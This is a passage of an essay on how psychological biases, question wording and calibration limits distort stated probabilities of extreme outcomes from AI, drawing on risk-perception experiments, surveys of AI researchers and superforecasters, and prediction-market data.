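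Students who were told that publicity, vividness and personal memories lead people astray, and were asked to correct for this, did no better than students who received no warning. The mean estimated ratio between stroke and botulism rose only from 106 to 135. In a second attempt, students saw the earlier group's wrong answers and tried to improve on them. About 54% of the answers from students who also received an explanation of the errors were closer to the truth, compared with 52% from students who did not.

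### Giving a known probability too much weight

Probability weighting appears even when people are told the probabilities. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles with stated probabilities and certain amounts of money. A 1% chance of winning $200 is worth $2 on average, but the median student valued it at $10.

The researchers described such choices with a function that converts a stated probability p into a decision weight w, the importance that the outcome receives in the choice:

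w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median fitted values of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.5% for a gain and 4.0% for a loss, so a person acts as if the chance were about 4 to 5.5 times as large as she knows it to be. Large probabilities get too little weight, with a 50% chance of a gain weighted at about 42%.

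For a utopia with a probability of 10% and a catastrophe with a probability of 1%, the function gives weights of about 19% and 4.0%. Utopia is 10 times as likely as catastrophe, but its weight is only 4.7 times as large. Someone who chose by instinct would therefore act as though utopia were only 4.7 times as likely, even if she had just written down the correct ratio. She could avoid this error by putting the probabilities into an expected-value formula. Her stated ratio is already correct, so adjusting it for probability weighting would make it wrong.

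This example extrapolates a long way, from choices about a few hundred dollars to the fate of humanity. Tversky and Kahneman also note that the function is a good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them completely, so we can infer little from the formula about how anyone would respond to a one-in-a-million risk.

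### When people learn from experience

The pattern reverses when people learn the probabilities by trying the options. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel choices between gambles. Half read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice for real money.

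In one problem, participants chose between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points. Of those who read a description of the options, 64% chose the 2.5% chance, compared with 12% of those who learned by sampling. In another problem, participants chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The risky option was chosen by 36% of those who read the description and 72% of those who sampled. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

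Small samples explain much of this. The median participant pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. In a problem with a 10% chance of 32 points, 18 of the 25 people in the experience group never saw the 32. Even with larger samples, people are more likely to see too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning, about 392 will see fewer than the expected two wins and 323 will see more.

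People's choices depended strongly on the outcomes they saw. In the problem with the 10% chance, only one of the 19 people who saw the 32 less often than expected chose the gamble offering it, compared with four of the six who saw it at least as often as expected.

People may also give more weight to recent draws. Hertwig and colleagues split each participant's draws into an earlier and a later half and used the average payoffs in each half to predict the final choice. The later half predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so favouring recent draws reduces its influence even in a large sample.

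Researchers have disagreed about whether bad luck in sampling fully explains the results. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error could account for the gap, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain. If Fox and Hadar are right, many participants responded sensibly to the few draws they had seen, but those draws misrepresented the odds.

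### How compression changes a ratio

A simple model describes how stated probabilities can differ systematically from true ones. Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney proposed in 2012 that the relationship is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

logit(stated) = g × logit(true) + (1 − g) × logit(p₀)

Here logit means the log odds, and p₀ is the one probability that the person reports correctly. If g is 1, all her answers are correct. If g is below 1, she pulls every probability towards p₀, so she overestimates probabilities below it and underestimates those above it.

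The consequence for a ratio follows from writing the equation once for utopia and once for catastrophe, then subtracting. If g and p₀ are the same for both, the p₀ terms cancel:

logit(stated utopia) − logit(stated catastrophe) = g × [logit(true utopia) − logit(true catastrophe)]

A difference in log odds is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so if the true odds of utopia are R times the true odds of catastrophe, the person reports a ratio of R^g. With g = 0.5, she reports a true ratio of 100 as 10 and one of 10,000 as 100.

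The outcome ratio compares probabilities instead of odds, so the cancellation is only approximate, but it is close when both probabilities are small. Suppose the true probabilities are 10% for utopia and 0.1% for catastrophe, so the outcome ratio is 100. With g = 0.5 and p₀ = 10%, the person states 10% and about 1.04%, a ratio of 9.6. With p₀ = 50%, she states 25% and about 3.1%, a ratio of 8.2. The stated probabilities are two to three times as high in the second case, but their ratio is only about 15% lower.

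Compression cannot reverse the order of two outcomes that share the same g and p₀, so someone who reports that utopia is more likely than catastrophe would be right. But the decision also depends on the size of the outcome ratio, because the rule compares it with the value ratio. If the value ratio is 30, a true outcome ratio of 100 makes the future worth having, but the compressed ratio of 10 would make it seem not worth having.

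Anyone who knew g could undo the compression by raising the stated ratio to the power 1/g. A stated ratio of 10 would become 100 if g were 0.5, but about 27 if g were 0.7. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that a statistical correction of this kind might be the best remedy for their participants' compression. They could estimate the correction because they had the true death rates, but no such data exist for long-run futures.

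The exponents in their ratio task, 0.57 and 0.70, correspond roughly to g, because all the annual death rates were below 1%, where odds and probabilities are almost equal. The model fits imperfectly, since it implies a multiplier of 1 in front of the power and the fitted lines had multipliers of 1.40 and 2.03. The curve of direct estimates was also flatter among the rarest causes, so a single g would understate the compression there.

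Experiments on tasks unrelated to death also support the general pattern. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* (2021), 22 people watched a series of displays and reported the relative frequency in the last one. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the reverse, which corresponds to a g above 1. In *Dissecting Bayes* (2024), people saw samples of 5 or 30 points and estimated how much probability lay within marked intervals. They overestimated it for small and medium intervals.

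*The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* (2025) uses the model to describe biases in how people rate their confidence in their own perceptions. The paper takes the model as an assumption, so it adds no new evidence about rare events.

### When one outcome is more vivid

The cancellation fails if utopia and catastrophe have different values of p₀ or g. A difference in p₀ is easy to work through. The stated odds ratio is then R^g multiplied by an extra factor:

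(odds of p₀ for utopia / odds of p₀ for catastrophe)^(1 − g)

Suppose g is 0.5 and a person pulls her estimates for utopia towards 10% and her estimates for catastrophe towards 30%, perhaps because she finds catastrophe easier to imagine. The extra factor is about 0.51, so she reports a true odds ratio of 100 as 5.1 instead of 10. She reports a true ratio of 3 as about 0.9, which puts the two outcomes in the wrong order.

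Such event-specific errors can be large. For motor vehicle accidents and diabetes, the students' line of best fit predicts a judged ratio of about 1.7, but their mean answer was 356, about 200 times as high. The two groups' errors were also very similar, with a correlation of 0.90 between the students' and League members' deviations from their lines. Averaging over more people would therefore not have removed these errors.

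Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that vividness and news coverage were partly responsible. They searched a local newspaper over 184 days and found that it reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common. It reported no deaths from diabetes, breast cancer or tuberculosis. Relative to the general trend, participants overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and floods, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as asthma and diabetes.

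This explanation has not held up well. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with later studies in Germany and Switzerland that had measured both judgements and media coverage. The media overrepresented dramatic risks in all three datasets, but only the 1978 participants reliably overestimated them. The combined data favoured the view that people do not distort dramatic and undramatic risks differently. Further analyses suggested that people rely more on deaths among those they know than on deaths in the news.

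Pachur compared the rank order of the causes, which stays the same when all the estimates are squeezed closer together, so his result does not count against compression in general. It does weaken the case for assuming that people must overestimate the likelihood of a catastrophe just because it is dramatic. It is hard to know what replaces personal acquaintance when nobody has experienced the outcome. Stories and arguments may have more influence than they do for ordinary causes of death, or people may discount them for the same reason that they seem to discount the news.

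### Outcomes that have never happened

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the same biases affect judgements about hazards without adequate statistics, such as nuclear waste disposal, and might be stronger there. Their comparisons offer some support, since people judged the frequencies of words best, occupations less well and causes of death worst, in line with how much exposure they probably had to each. Nobody has been exposed to completed long-run futures, so if the trend extends to them, people would judge them very poorly.

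The direction of the error is less predictable. A person who has read detailed scenarios of AI takeover knows the risk from description, like the participants who read the odds, but she also has to judge whether the description is right. In her own experience, civilisation has never collapsed. If the risk of collapse were 1% a year, she would have about a 60% chance of living through 50 years without seeing one. Her experience is even less informative about human extinction, because no one alive to answer the question could have seen it happen.

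Overestimation alone doesn't explain the forecasts either. In the 1978 experiment, people's mean estimate for a cause that had killed no one was dozens of deaths. By contrast, many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and a few superforecasters, gave an extreme outcome a probability of exactly zero. The log-odds model never turns a positive probability into zero when g is above zero. A zero for catastrophe raises the outcome ratio, whereas compression would shrink it.

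## How much do anchors, wording and the list of options move the answer?

Changing the form of a question can shift a stated probability of catastrophe by several orders of magnitude. The clearest case comes from a public survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

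The institute then asked the same group again in a different way. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the experiment in a 2024 interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris). Participants first read about ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million from AI.

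The odds answer for extinction, 1 in 15 million, is 750,000 times lower than the percentage answer, 5%. If someone gives utopia a 10% chance and counts only extinction as a catastrophe, the ratio of utopia to catastrophe is 2 using the percentage answer and 1.5 million using the odds answer.

We can't tell from this survey why the answers fell so far, because the format and the example numbers changed together. Participants were also answering for the second time, and seeing the question again alongside tiny numbers may have suggested to them that their first answer was too high. Commenters on the institute's announcement proposed separating the two main changes by showing one group the tiny examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group everyday examples as odds, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die.

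Karger's team tried a different set of examples without the lowest ones, and several participants chose the lowest remaining number. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to convey that the risk is very low. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" is more a way of saying "very unlikely" than an estimate, and it makes little sense to divide by it.

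The ratio of AI extinction to all extinction changed much less between formats than the underlying probabilities did. The median for AI extinction was 40% of the median for all extinction in the percentage format and 50% in the odds format. A ratio between catastrophic and utopian outcomes might be similarly stable if people gave both probabilities in the same format, but the published results include no such figures for utopia. The two extinction questions are also unusually closely related, since AI extinction is one form of extinction. People who group extinction with rare events like lightning strikes may not think of utopia the same way.

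An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that a smaller effect could still be a thousandfold drop. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on either group, so the size of the effect among them was unknown.

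Grace doubts that the AI researchers who gave a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment meant something far smaller. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents wrote 10% or 50%, which can hardly mean minuscule chances. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, even though they had presumably encountered other rare events by then.

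The last point is good evidence, but people who already find the risk plausible may also think about it more. The point about whole numbers depends on people having a number in mind before they answer, and some may not. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI. When the interviewer asked whether she thought the chance was zero, she said no, maybe 15%.

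### Numbers that people see first

In experiments published in 1989, the psychologist Scott Plous studied how anchors affect estimates of the chance of a nuclear war, a catastrophe that had never happened. He asked some people whether the chance was higher or lower than 1%, and others whether it was higher or lower than a figure of 90% or more. Everyone then gave their own estimate. Compared with people who had seen no figure, those given the low figure made lower estimates and those given the high one made higher estimates, even though neither figure was evidence about the risk.

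An anchor's effect on an outcome ratio depends on whether it shifts one probability or both. Suppose a person believes that utopia has a 10% chance and catastrophe a 1% chance, so her ratio is 10. Before writing down the catastrophe figure, she reads in a headline that experts put the risk at 5%, and she moves 30% of the way towards that number in log odds. She then states about 1.6%, and her ratio drops to about 6. If she had instead read "1 in 10 million" and moved the same share of the way, she would have stated about 0.03%, for a ratio of more than 300. Extreme anchors can change the ratio this much because they are so far from the original estimate on the log-odds scale.

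One-sided anchors are likely in practice. The AI researchers' median of 5% made headlines in January 2024, and no figure for utopia is nearly as famous. The tournament also gave participants earlier expert estimates of the risks where these existed, which makes it harder to treat their forecasts as independent of those estimates.

A reference number can also improve an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill somewhat more people than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. The reference number helped because she had some idea of how the two hazards compare. It is much harder to say whether the chance of extinction from AI is closer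 to that of the coin toss or the newborn president.

### Scales with more room at the bottom

Even without a reference number, people take hints from the answer scale about which answers are normal. In a 2000 study by Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor, clinicians read case summaries of psychiatric patients and judged how likely each was to harm someone after leaving hospital. Clinicians whose scale offered more small probabilities to choose from gave lower answers. Training in such judgements did not remove the effect.

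The researchers also compared percentages with frequencies such as "10 out of 100". The clinicians gave lower numbers on average on frequency scales, but they considered a patient more dangerous at 10 out of 100 than at 10%. In a related test, 41% of clinicians who read the risk as a frequency refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% of those who read the same risk as a percentage.

This may explain part of the drop in the extinction survey. If "1 in 1,000" sounds more alarming than "0.1%", people with the same mild worry will choose a smaller number in the odds format. The study also gives some reason to doubt that expertise protects people from this effect, because the clinicians were judging cases from their own field. But their answers shifted by far less than a factor of 750,000.

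A coarse scale can also hide differences. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose from seven ranges, and only the lowest, "Under 5%", covered probabilities below the AI researchers' median. The audience's median answer was the middle range, 40–60%, which may reflect a sincere view, but unsure people might also choose it. To calculate averages, the survey's organisers counted every answer in the lowest range as 2.5%. For someone who believed the risk was one in a million, this would make the outcome ratio 25,000 times too low.

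### How many options are on the list

When people divide 100% among several outcomes, the number of outcomes listed affects their answers. In a 2005 paper, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this partition dependence and proposed that people start by giving every listed option an equal share, then adjust too little for what they believe. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

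A simple model makes the consequence for ratios easy to see. Suppose a person believes that the extremely good outcome has a 10% chance and the extremely bad one a 5% chance, and that she moves 30% of the way from her beliefs to an equal split. With five options, an equal split gives each 20%, so she states

good: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%

bad: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%

Now suppose the survey's designers replace the bad option with extinction, permanent disempowerment and a future worse than an empty universe. The list now has seven options, so an equal split would give each about 14.3%. The good outcome gets 11.3%, and the three bad ones get 16.4% in total.

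| List of outcomes | Stated good | Stated bad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual beliefs | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| Five options | 13% | 9.5% | 1.4 |
| Seven options, with the bad outcome split in three | 11.3% | 16.4% | 0.7 |
| Nine options, with both extremes split in three | 17% | 13.5% | 1.3 |

Her beliefs are the same in every row, but splitting only the bad outcome makes her appear to think catastrophe is more likely than utopia. Splitting the good outcome in the same way restores the correct order, although the ratio is still too low. Survey designers who want to know which kind of catastrophe people fear should list several kinds, but they then need to divide the good outcomes just as finely.

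The 30% in this example is probably too high for most AI researchers. An equal split over five options gives each one 20%, so someone who moves 30% of the way from their beliefs to an equal split states at least 6% for every option. A researcher who wrote 5% for extremely bad outcomes moved at most a quarter of the way, and one who wrote zero didn't move at all. But even a smaller shift can change the ratio considerably. If a researcher who stated 10% and 5% had moved a fifth of the way, the underlying beliefs would be 7.5% and 1.25%, a ratio of 6 instead of 2.

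A yes-or-no question also has two options, and an equal split between them would put catastrophe at 50%. This may be one reason the mean in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was 9% on the five-option list but 16.2% on the yes-or-no question, though the two questions also described somewhat different events. But the median was 5% both times, and anyone who answered 5% or less to the yes-or-no question can have moved at most a tenth of the way to 50%. If partition dependence explains the gap between the means, it must have affected mainly a minority of respondents.

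Splitting an outcome can raise its probability even when people never see a full list. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this with support theory in 1994. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of description A, when B is the alternative, is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

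where s is the "support" for a description, or how strong the evidence for it seems. A more detailed description reminds people of more ways in which the event could happen, which tends to increase its support.

In one of their experiments, students estimated on average a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. Judging accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately raised the total for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%. The implied ratio of natural to unnatural deaths is about 1.8 when neither category is split. Splitting only the unnatural causes lowers it to 1.1, and splitting only the natural causes raises it to 2.3. All three ratios are far below the true one, which was more than 10.

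People give an outcome less probability when it is left off the list. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to divide probability among the reasons a car might fail to start. With a full list, "all other problems" got about 8%. When the researchers removed several causes from the list, that category should have risen to about 47% to include them, but it rose only to about 14%. Likewise, if a survey's only example of an extremely bad outcome is extinction, the answers may leave out most of the probability people would give to futures worse than extinction if asked about them directly.

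### Several wordings for similar events

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned AI researchers different versions of some questions, so their surveys can measure how wording affects people who know the field. In 2023, each respondent saw one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause or time limit in the question | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
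|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The second question describes one way the first event could happen, so it should not get a higher probability. Support theory would predict this mistake, because a specific mechanism makes the event easier to picture. But the evidence is weaker than the medians suggest, because most people answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents give at least 10%. That share differed by only four percentage points between the two questions, which could be chance, although the 2022 survey had the same two medians. Still, combining these medians with a 10% chance of utopia gives a utopia-to-catastrophe ratio of 2 with the first wording and 1 with the second.

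Wording had a clearer effect on forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. One group gave the probability of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The probability reached 50% after 34 years in the first group's answers and after 17 years in the second group's. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, these answers would imply probabilities of about 34% and 56% within 20 years. That difference is substantial, but small compared with the change in the public's answers when they were asked for odds instead of percentages.

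The gap is still larger between two questions that seem nearly the same. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* they gave the same chance by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should not be much later than the first, if at all. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this as a sign that the experts were not thinking carefully.

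The gap may have other explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to make forecasts for four jobs, including surgeon, and then think of a job that would be among the last to become automatable. This may have reminded them of obstacles and pushed their answers later. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap.

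Grace accepts that expert predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable" across framings, and gives this as the reason for asking several versions of the same question. Asking several versions reveals the inconsistency, but it does not show which version comes closest to what people believe. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared the two formats used for timelines by asking 1,147 people about continuous quantities. Asking for values at fixed probabilities measured forecasting skill more reliably than asking for probabilities at fixed values. This helps to tell good forecasters from bad ones, but it does not establish that 17 years was a better answer than 34.

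### Do the survey questions lead people towards doom?

Some AI researchers object to the whole approach of the AI Impacts surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, from early 2024, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher expects.

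The assumption that such machines arrive matters for the 5% figure but much less for the ratio. A researcher might give extremely good outcomes 10% and extremely bad ones 5% under that assumption, but think there is only a 50% chance that the machines ever arrive. Her overall probabilities of extreme outcomes from the machines are then 5% and 2.5%. Both are halved, so the ratio is still 2. It would change only if she also counted extreme outcomes with other causes.

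Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. A question with a stated mechanism would be easier to interpret, but if support theory is right, it might also get higher answers. The question about losing control of AI includes a mechanism in general terms, and its median answer was the highest of the three.

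Grace replies that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction, even as an example. Her team also tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered. These precautions reduce the chance that respondents misunderstood the questions or felt steered from the start. They do less to address Dietterich's broader complaint that most respondents probably did no careful risk analysis and never had to justify their numbers.

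A 2025 survey of AI researchers by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London included open-ended questions. These avoid suggesting extinction to people who would not have thought of it, but they measure what comes to mind first. A person who never mentions extinction might still give it a 5% chance if asked. Grace also considers the survey's methods weaker in most respects. It had 53% more respondents than her 2023 survey, but a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers. These figures affect how well the respondents represent the field, but they don't show which kind of question is better.

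### Forecasting the panel instead of the world

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows that people can misinterpret the answer to even a precisely worded question. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the figure was a forecast of the percentage of panel members who would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

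The two numbers can be far apart, as the pseudonymous writer titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The average vote share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The same calculation can be reversed to infer an expert's own probability from the vote share she forecasts. If she held these views of the panel and forecast 23%, her probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%.

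Nobody knows how many respondents made this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. Some of the answers may therefore be probabilities and others vote shares, and there is now no way to separate them.

The institute corrected the report after the criticism. It defended the question, saying that a vote can be scored in 2030, while people may still disagree then about how fast progress has been. It also noted that the error did not affect the report's main findings. Both points are fair, but an easily scored question is not much use for learning what experts believe if many of them answer a different question.

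The distinction between a vote share and a probability also affects estimates of catastrophe. Combining the panel's later medians, 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, into an overall figure requires a probability for each scenario. If every scenario other than the rapid one carried a 2% risk, a 23% chance of rapid progress would give an overall risk of 3.8%, and a 4% chance would give 2.3%. Reading a vote share as a probability could therefore make the denominator of an outcome ratio about 1.6 times as large as it should be.

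*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest of the survey's three scenarios is extremely aggressive. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, with occasional human help. The institute's team replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. That makes the list logically complete, but respondents who expect much less progress must still first read three descriptions of a world with more of it.

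## Are good forecasters calibrated at extreme probabilities?

Good forecasters seem fairly well calibrated for events with a chance of 10% or 20%. There is much less evidence about their calibration for events with a chance of 1% or below, the range in which most superforecasters put extinction from AI. The main obstacle is that even a long record contains very few cases in which such an event happened.

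### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 events a 1% chance. If she is right, about 3 of them should happen. If the true chance is only 0.1%, the expected number is 0.3. If the events are independent, the chances of each result are as follows.

| Events that happen, out of 300 | If the true chance is 0.1% | If the true chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 5% |
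| 1 | 22% | 15% |
| 2 | 3% | 22% |
| 3 or more | 0.4% | 58% |

If none of the 300 forecast events happens, the result favours a probability of 0.1% over 1% by about 15 to 1. If exactly one happens, it favours 0.1% by only 1.5 to 1, so the forecasts provide almost no evidence about which probability is right, even though one is ten times the other.

A record without any events also can't show how far below 1% the true rate is. If none of n independent events happens, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/n, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. The limit is 1% after 300 forecasts and 0.1% after 3,000. Lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million forecasts of unrelated events, since fifty questions about the same election provide little more evidence than one.

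Forecasting tournaments rank people with scoring rules, and this kind of error barely affects their scores. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

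Stating 1% when the true probability is 0.1% worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. Stating 51% when the true probability is 50% worsens it slightly more, by 0.0001. But the first error changes an outcome ratio tenfold, while the second changes it by 2%.

The logarithmic score distinguishes these errors better. Stating 1% when the true probability is 0.1% worsens the score by about 0.0067 nats on average, while stating 51% instead of 50% worsens it by about 0.0002. Stating 0.1% when the truth is 1% worsens it by about 0.014 nats, and a forecaster who gives zero to something that happens gets an infinitely bad score. But luck still affects scores far more than these errors do. A single 70% forecast that fails worsens the score by 1.2 nats, about as much as stating 1% instead of 0.1% on 180 questions. A person can therefore win a tournament without being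 well calibrated at 1%.

### What tournaments and platforms have found

The best-known evidence on superforecasters comes from a geopolitical tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared crowds of superforecasters with ordinary crowds more than three times as large. On the 136 questions of the final season, the superforecasters' Brier scores were 21% better.

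But the superforecasters were not better calibrated. Their calibration error was 0.009 in team polls, compared with 0.008 for the ordinary crowd, and 0.021 in prediction markets, compared with 0.011 for the others. Their whole advantage was in discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

These calibration errors are averages over all probabilities, so they are weak evidence about calibration at the extremes. The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, an error of 0.009 on this scale corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, though some of that gap is probably chance. Stating 1% on every question when the true probability was 0.1% would add an error of only 0.00016. The average difference between superforecasters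 and ordinary forecasters was 0.045, nearly 300 times as large.

The prices in the superforecasters' market showed one sign of systematic error. They became more accurate when Atanasov and colleagues pushed them towards 0 or 1 by multiplying the log odds by 1.32, which improved the Brier score from 0.173 to 0.161. This adjustment turns 10% into about 5.2% and 1% into about 0.23%, so the ratio between them rises from 10 to about 22. It is the same kind of correction as undoing compression in the log-odds model with g at about 0.76.

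Applying that correction to an estimate of extinction would be rash. The multiplier was the one that minimised Brier scores across all questions in earlier seasons, so questions with middling probabilities had by far the most influence on it. The improvement is good evidence that a price of 30% was often too high, but almost none that a price of 1% should have been 0.23%.

Large online platforms have more questions, but studies of them often group extreme probabilities into wide bands. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) looks at markets in which people bet on whether the market's creator will reach a personal goal. Traders were too optimistic mainly when the price was between 20% and 80%. Markets priced below 20% or above 80% were close to calibrated, as were markets on other topics.

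That is reassuring about 10% and 15%, but a band this wide could hide a large error at its lowest prices. Suppose it contains 100 markets priced at 15% and 100 at 1%. If all the prices are right, 16 events should happen on average. If the true chance in the second group is only 0.1%, the average is 15.1, a difference too small to detect.

### Longshots in prediction markets

Real-money prediction markets provide far larger samples. A contract pays one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies a probability of about 5%. The favourite–longshot bias is the tendency of bets on unlikely outcomes to earn lower returns than bets on likely ones. Economists have known about it for decades from horse racing, where gamblers overbet outsiders.

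Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found that cheap contracts were heavily overpriced on Kalshi, a US prediction market. They collected 313,972 prices from 2021 to April 2025, about a third of them at 10 cents or less. People who bought contracts at these low prices lost more than 60% of their money on average, after fees, so the events must have happened less than half as often as the prices implied. If a 5% estimate of catastrophe were too high by a factor of 2.5, and a 10% estimate of utopia were right, the true ratio of utopia to catastrophe would be 5 instead of 2.

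The same data cover the other extreme, because every "yes" bought at 5 cents is matched by a "no" bought at 95 cents. Contracts above 70 cents earned small positive returns, so likely events happened slightly more often than their prices implied. Small errors at high probabilities can also matter for a ratio. If someone gives catastrophe a 95% chance and the right figure is 98%, the ceiling on her ratio of utopia to catastrophe should be 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 19.

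Part of the loss on Kalshi may come from its pricing, which only allows whole numbers of cents from 1 to 99. A contract on a one-in-a-thousand event therefore costs at least ten times what it is worth. Bürgi and colleagues explain the overall pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. They also find some signs that the bias weakened in 2025.

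The evidence from Polymarket, another large prediction market, is more mixed. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed about 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Their result for purchases below 10 cents depends on what they average over. One "event" can include many markets. A presidential election, for example, can have one for each candidate. In the table, a positive probability error means that contracts paid off more often than their prices implied.

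| What gets equal weight | Average return | Average probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Each market | −6.3% | +0.24 percentage points |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.20 percentage points |
| All purchases pooled | −19.3% | −0.23 percentage points |

All the probability errors are below a quarter of a percentage point, but an error that small can be a large share of a small probability. The pooled figures imply that the average contract in this group cost about 1.2 cents and paid off slightly less than 1% of the time. A forecaster can be off by only a fraction of a percentage point and still be wrong by a fifth in relative terms, and the relative error is what carries over into a ratio.

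Even with so many trades, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled return runs from −47% to +8%, because all bets on one election depend on the same result and a few events attracted much of the money. The bias was clearest in politics, where bets on longshots lost 46% of the money spent on them. In sports, bets on longshots made money on average, although the confidence interval was very wide.

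Other work confirms that no single correction fits every market. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on both Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, but the size of the error depends on the subject and how long the market has left. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites studies of baseball and ice hockey betting that found the opposite bias.

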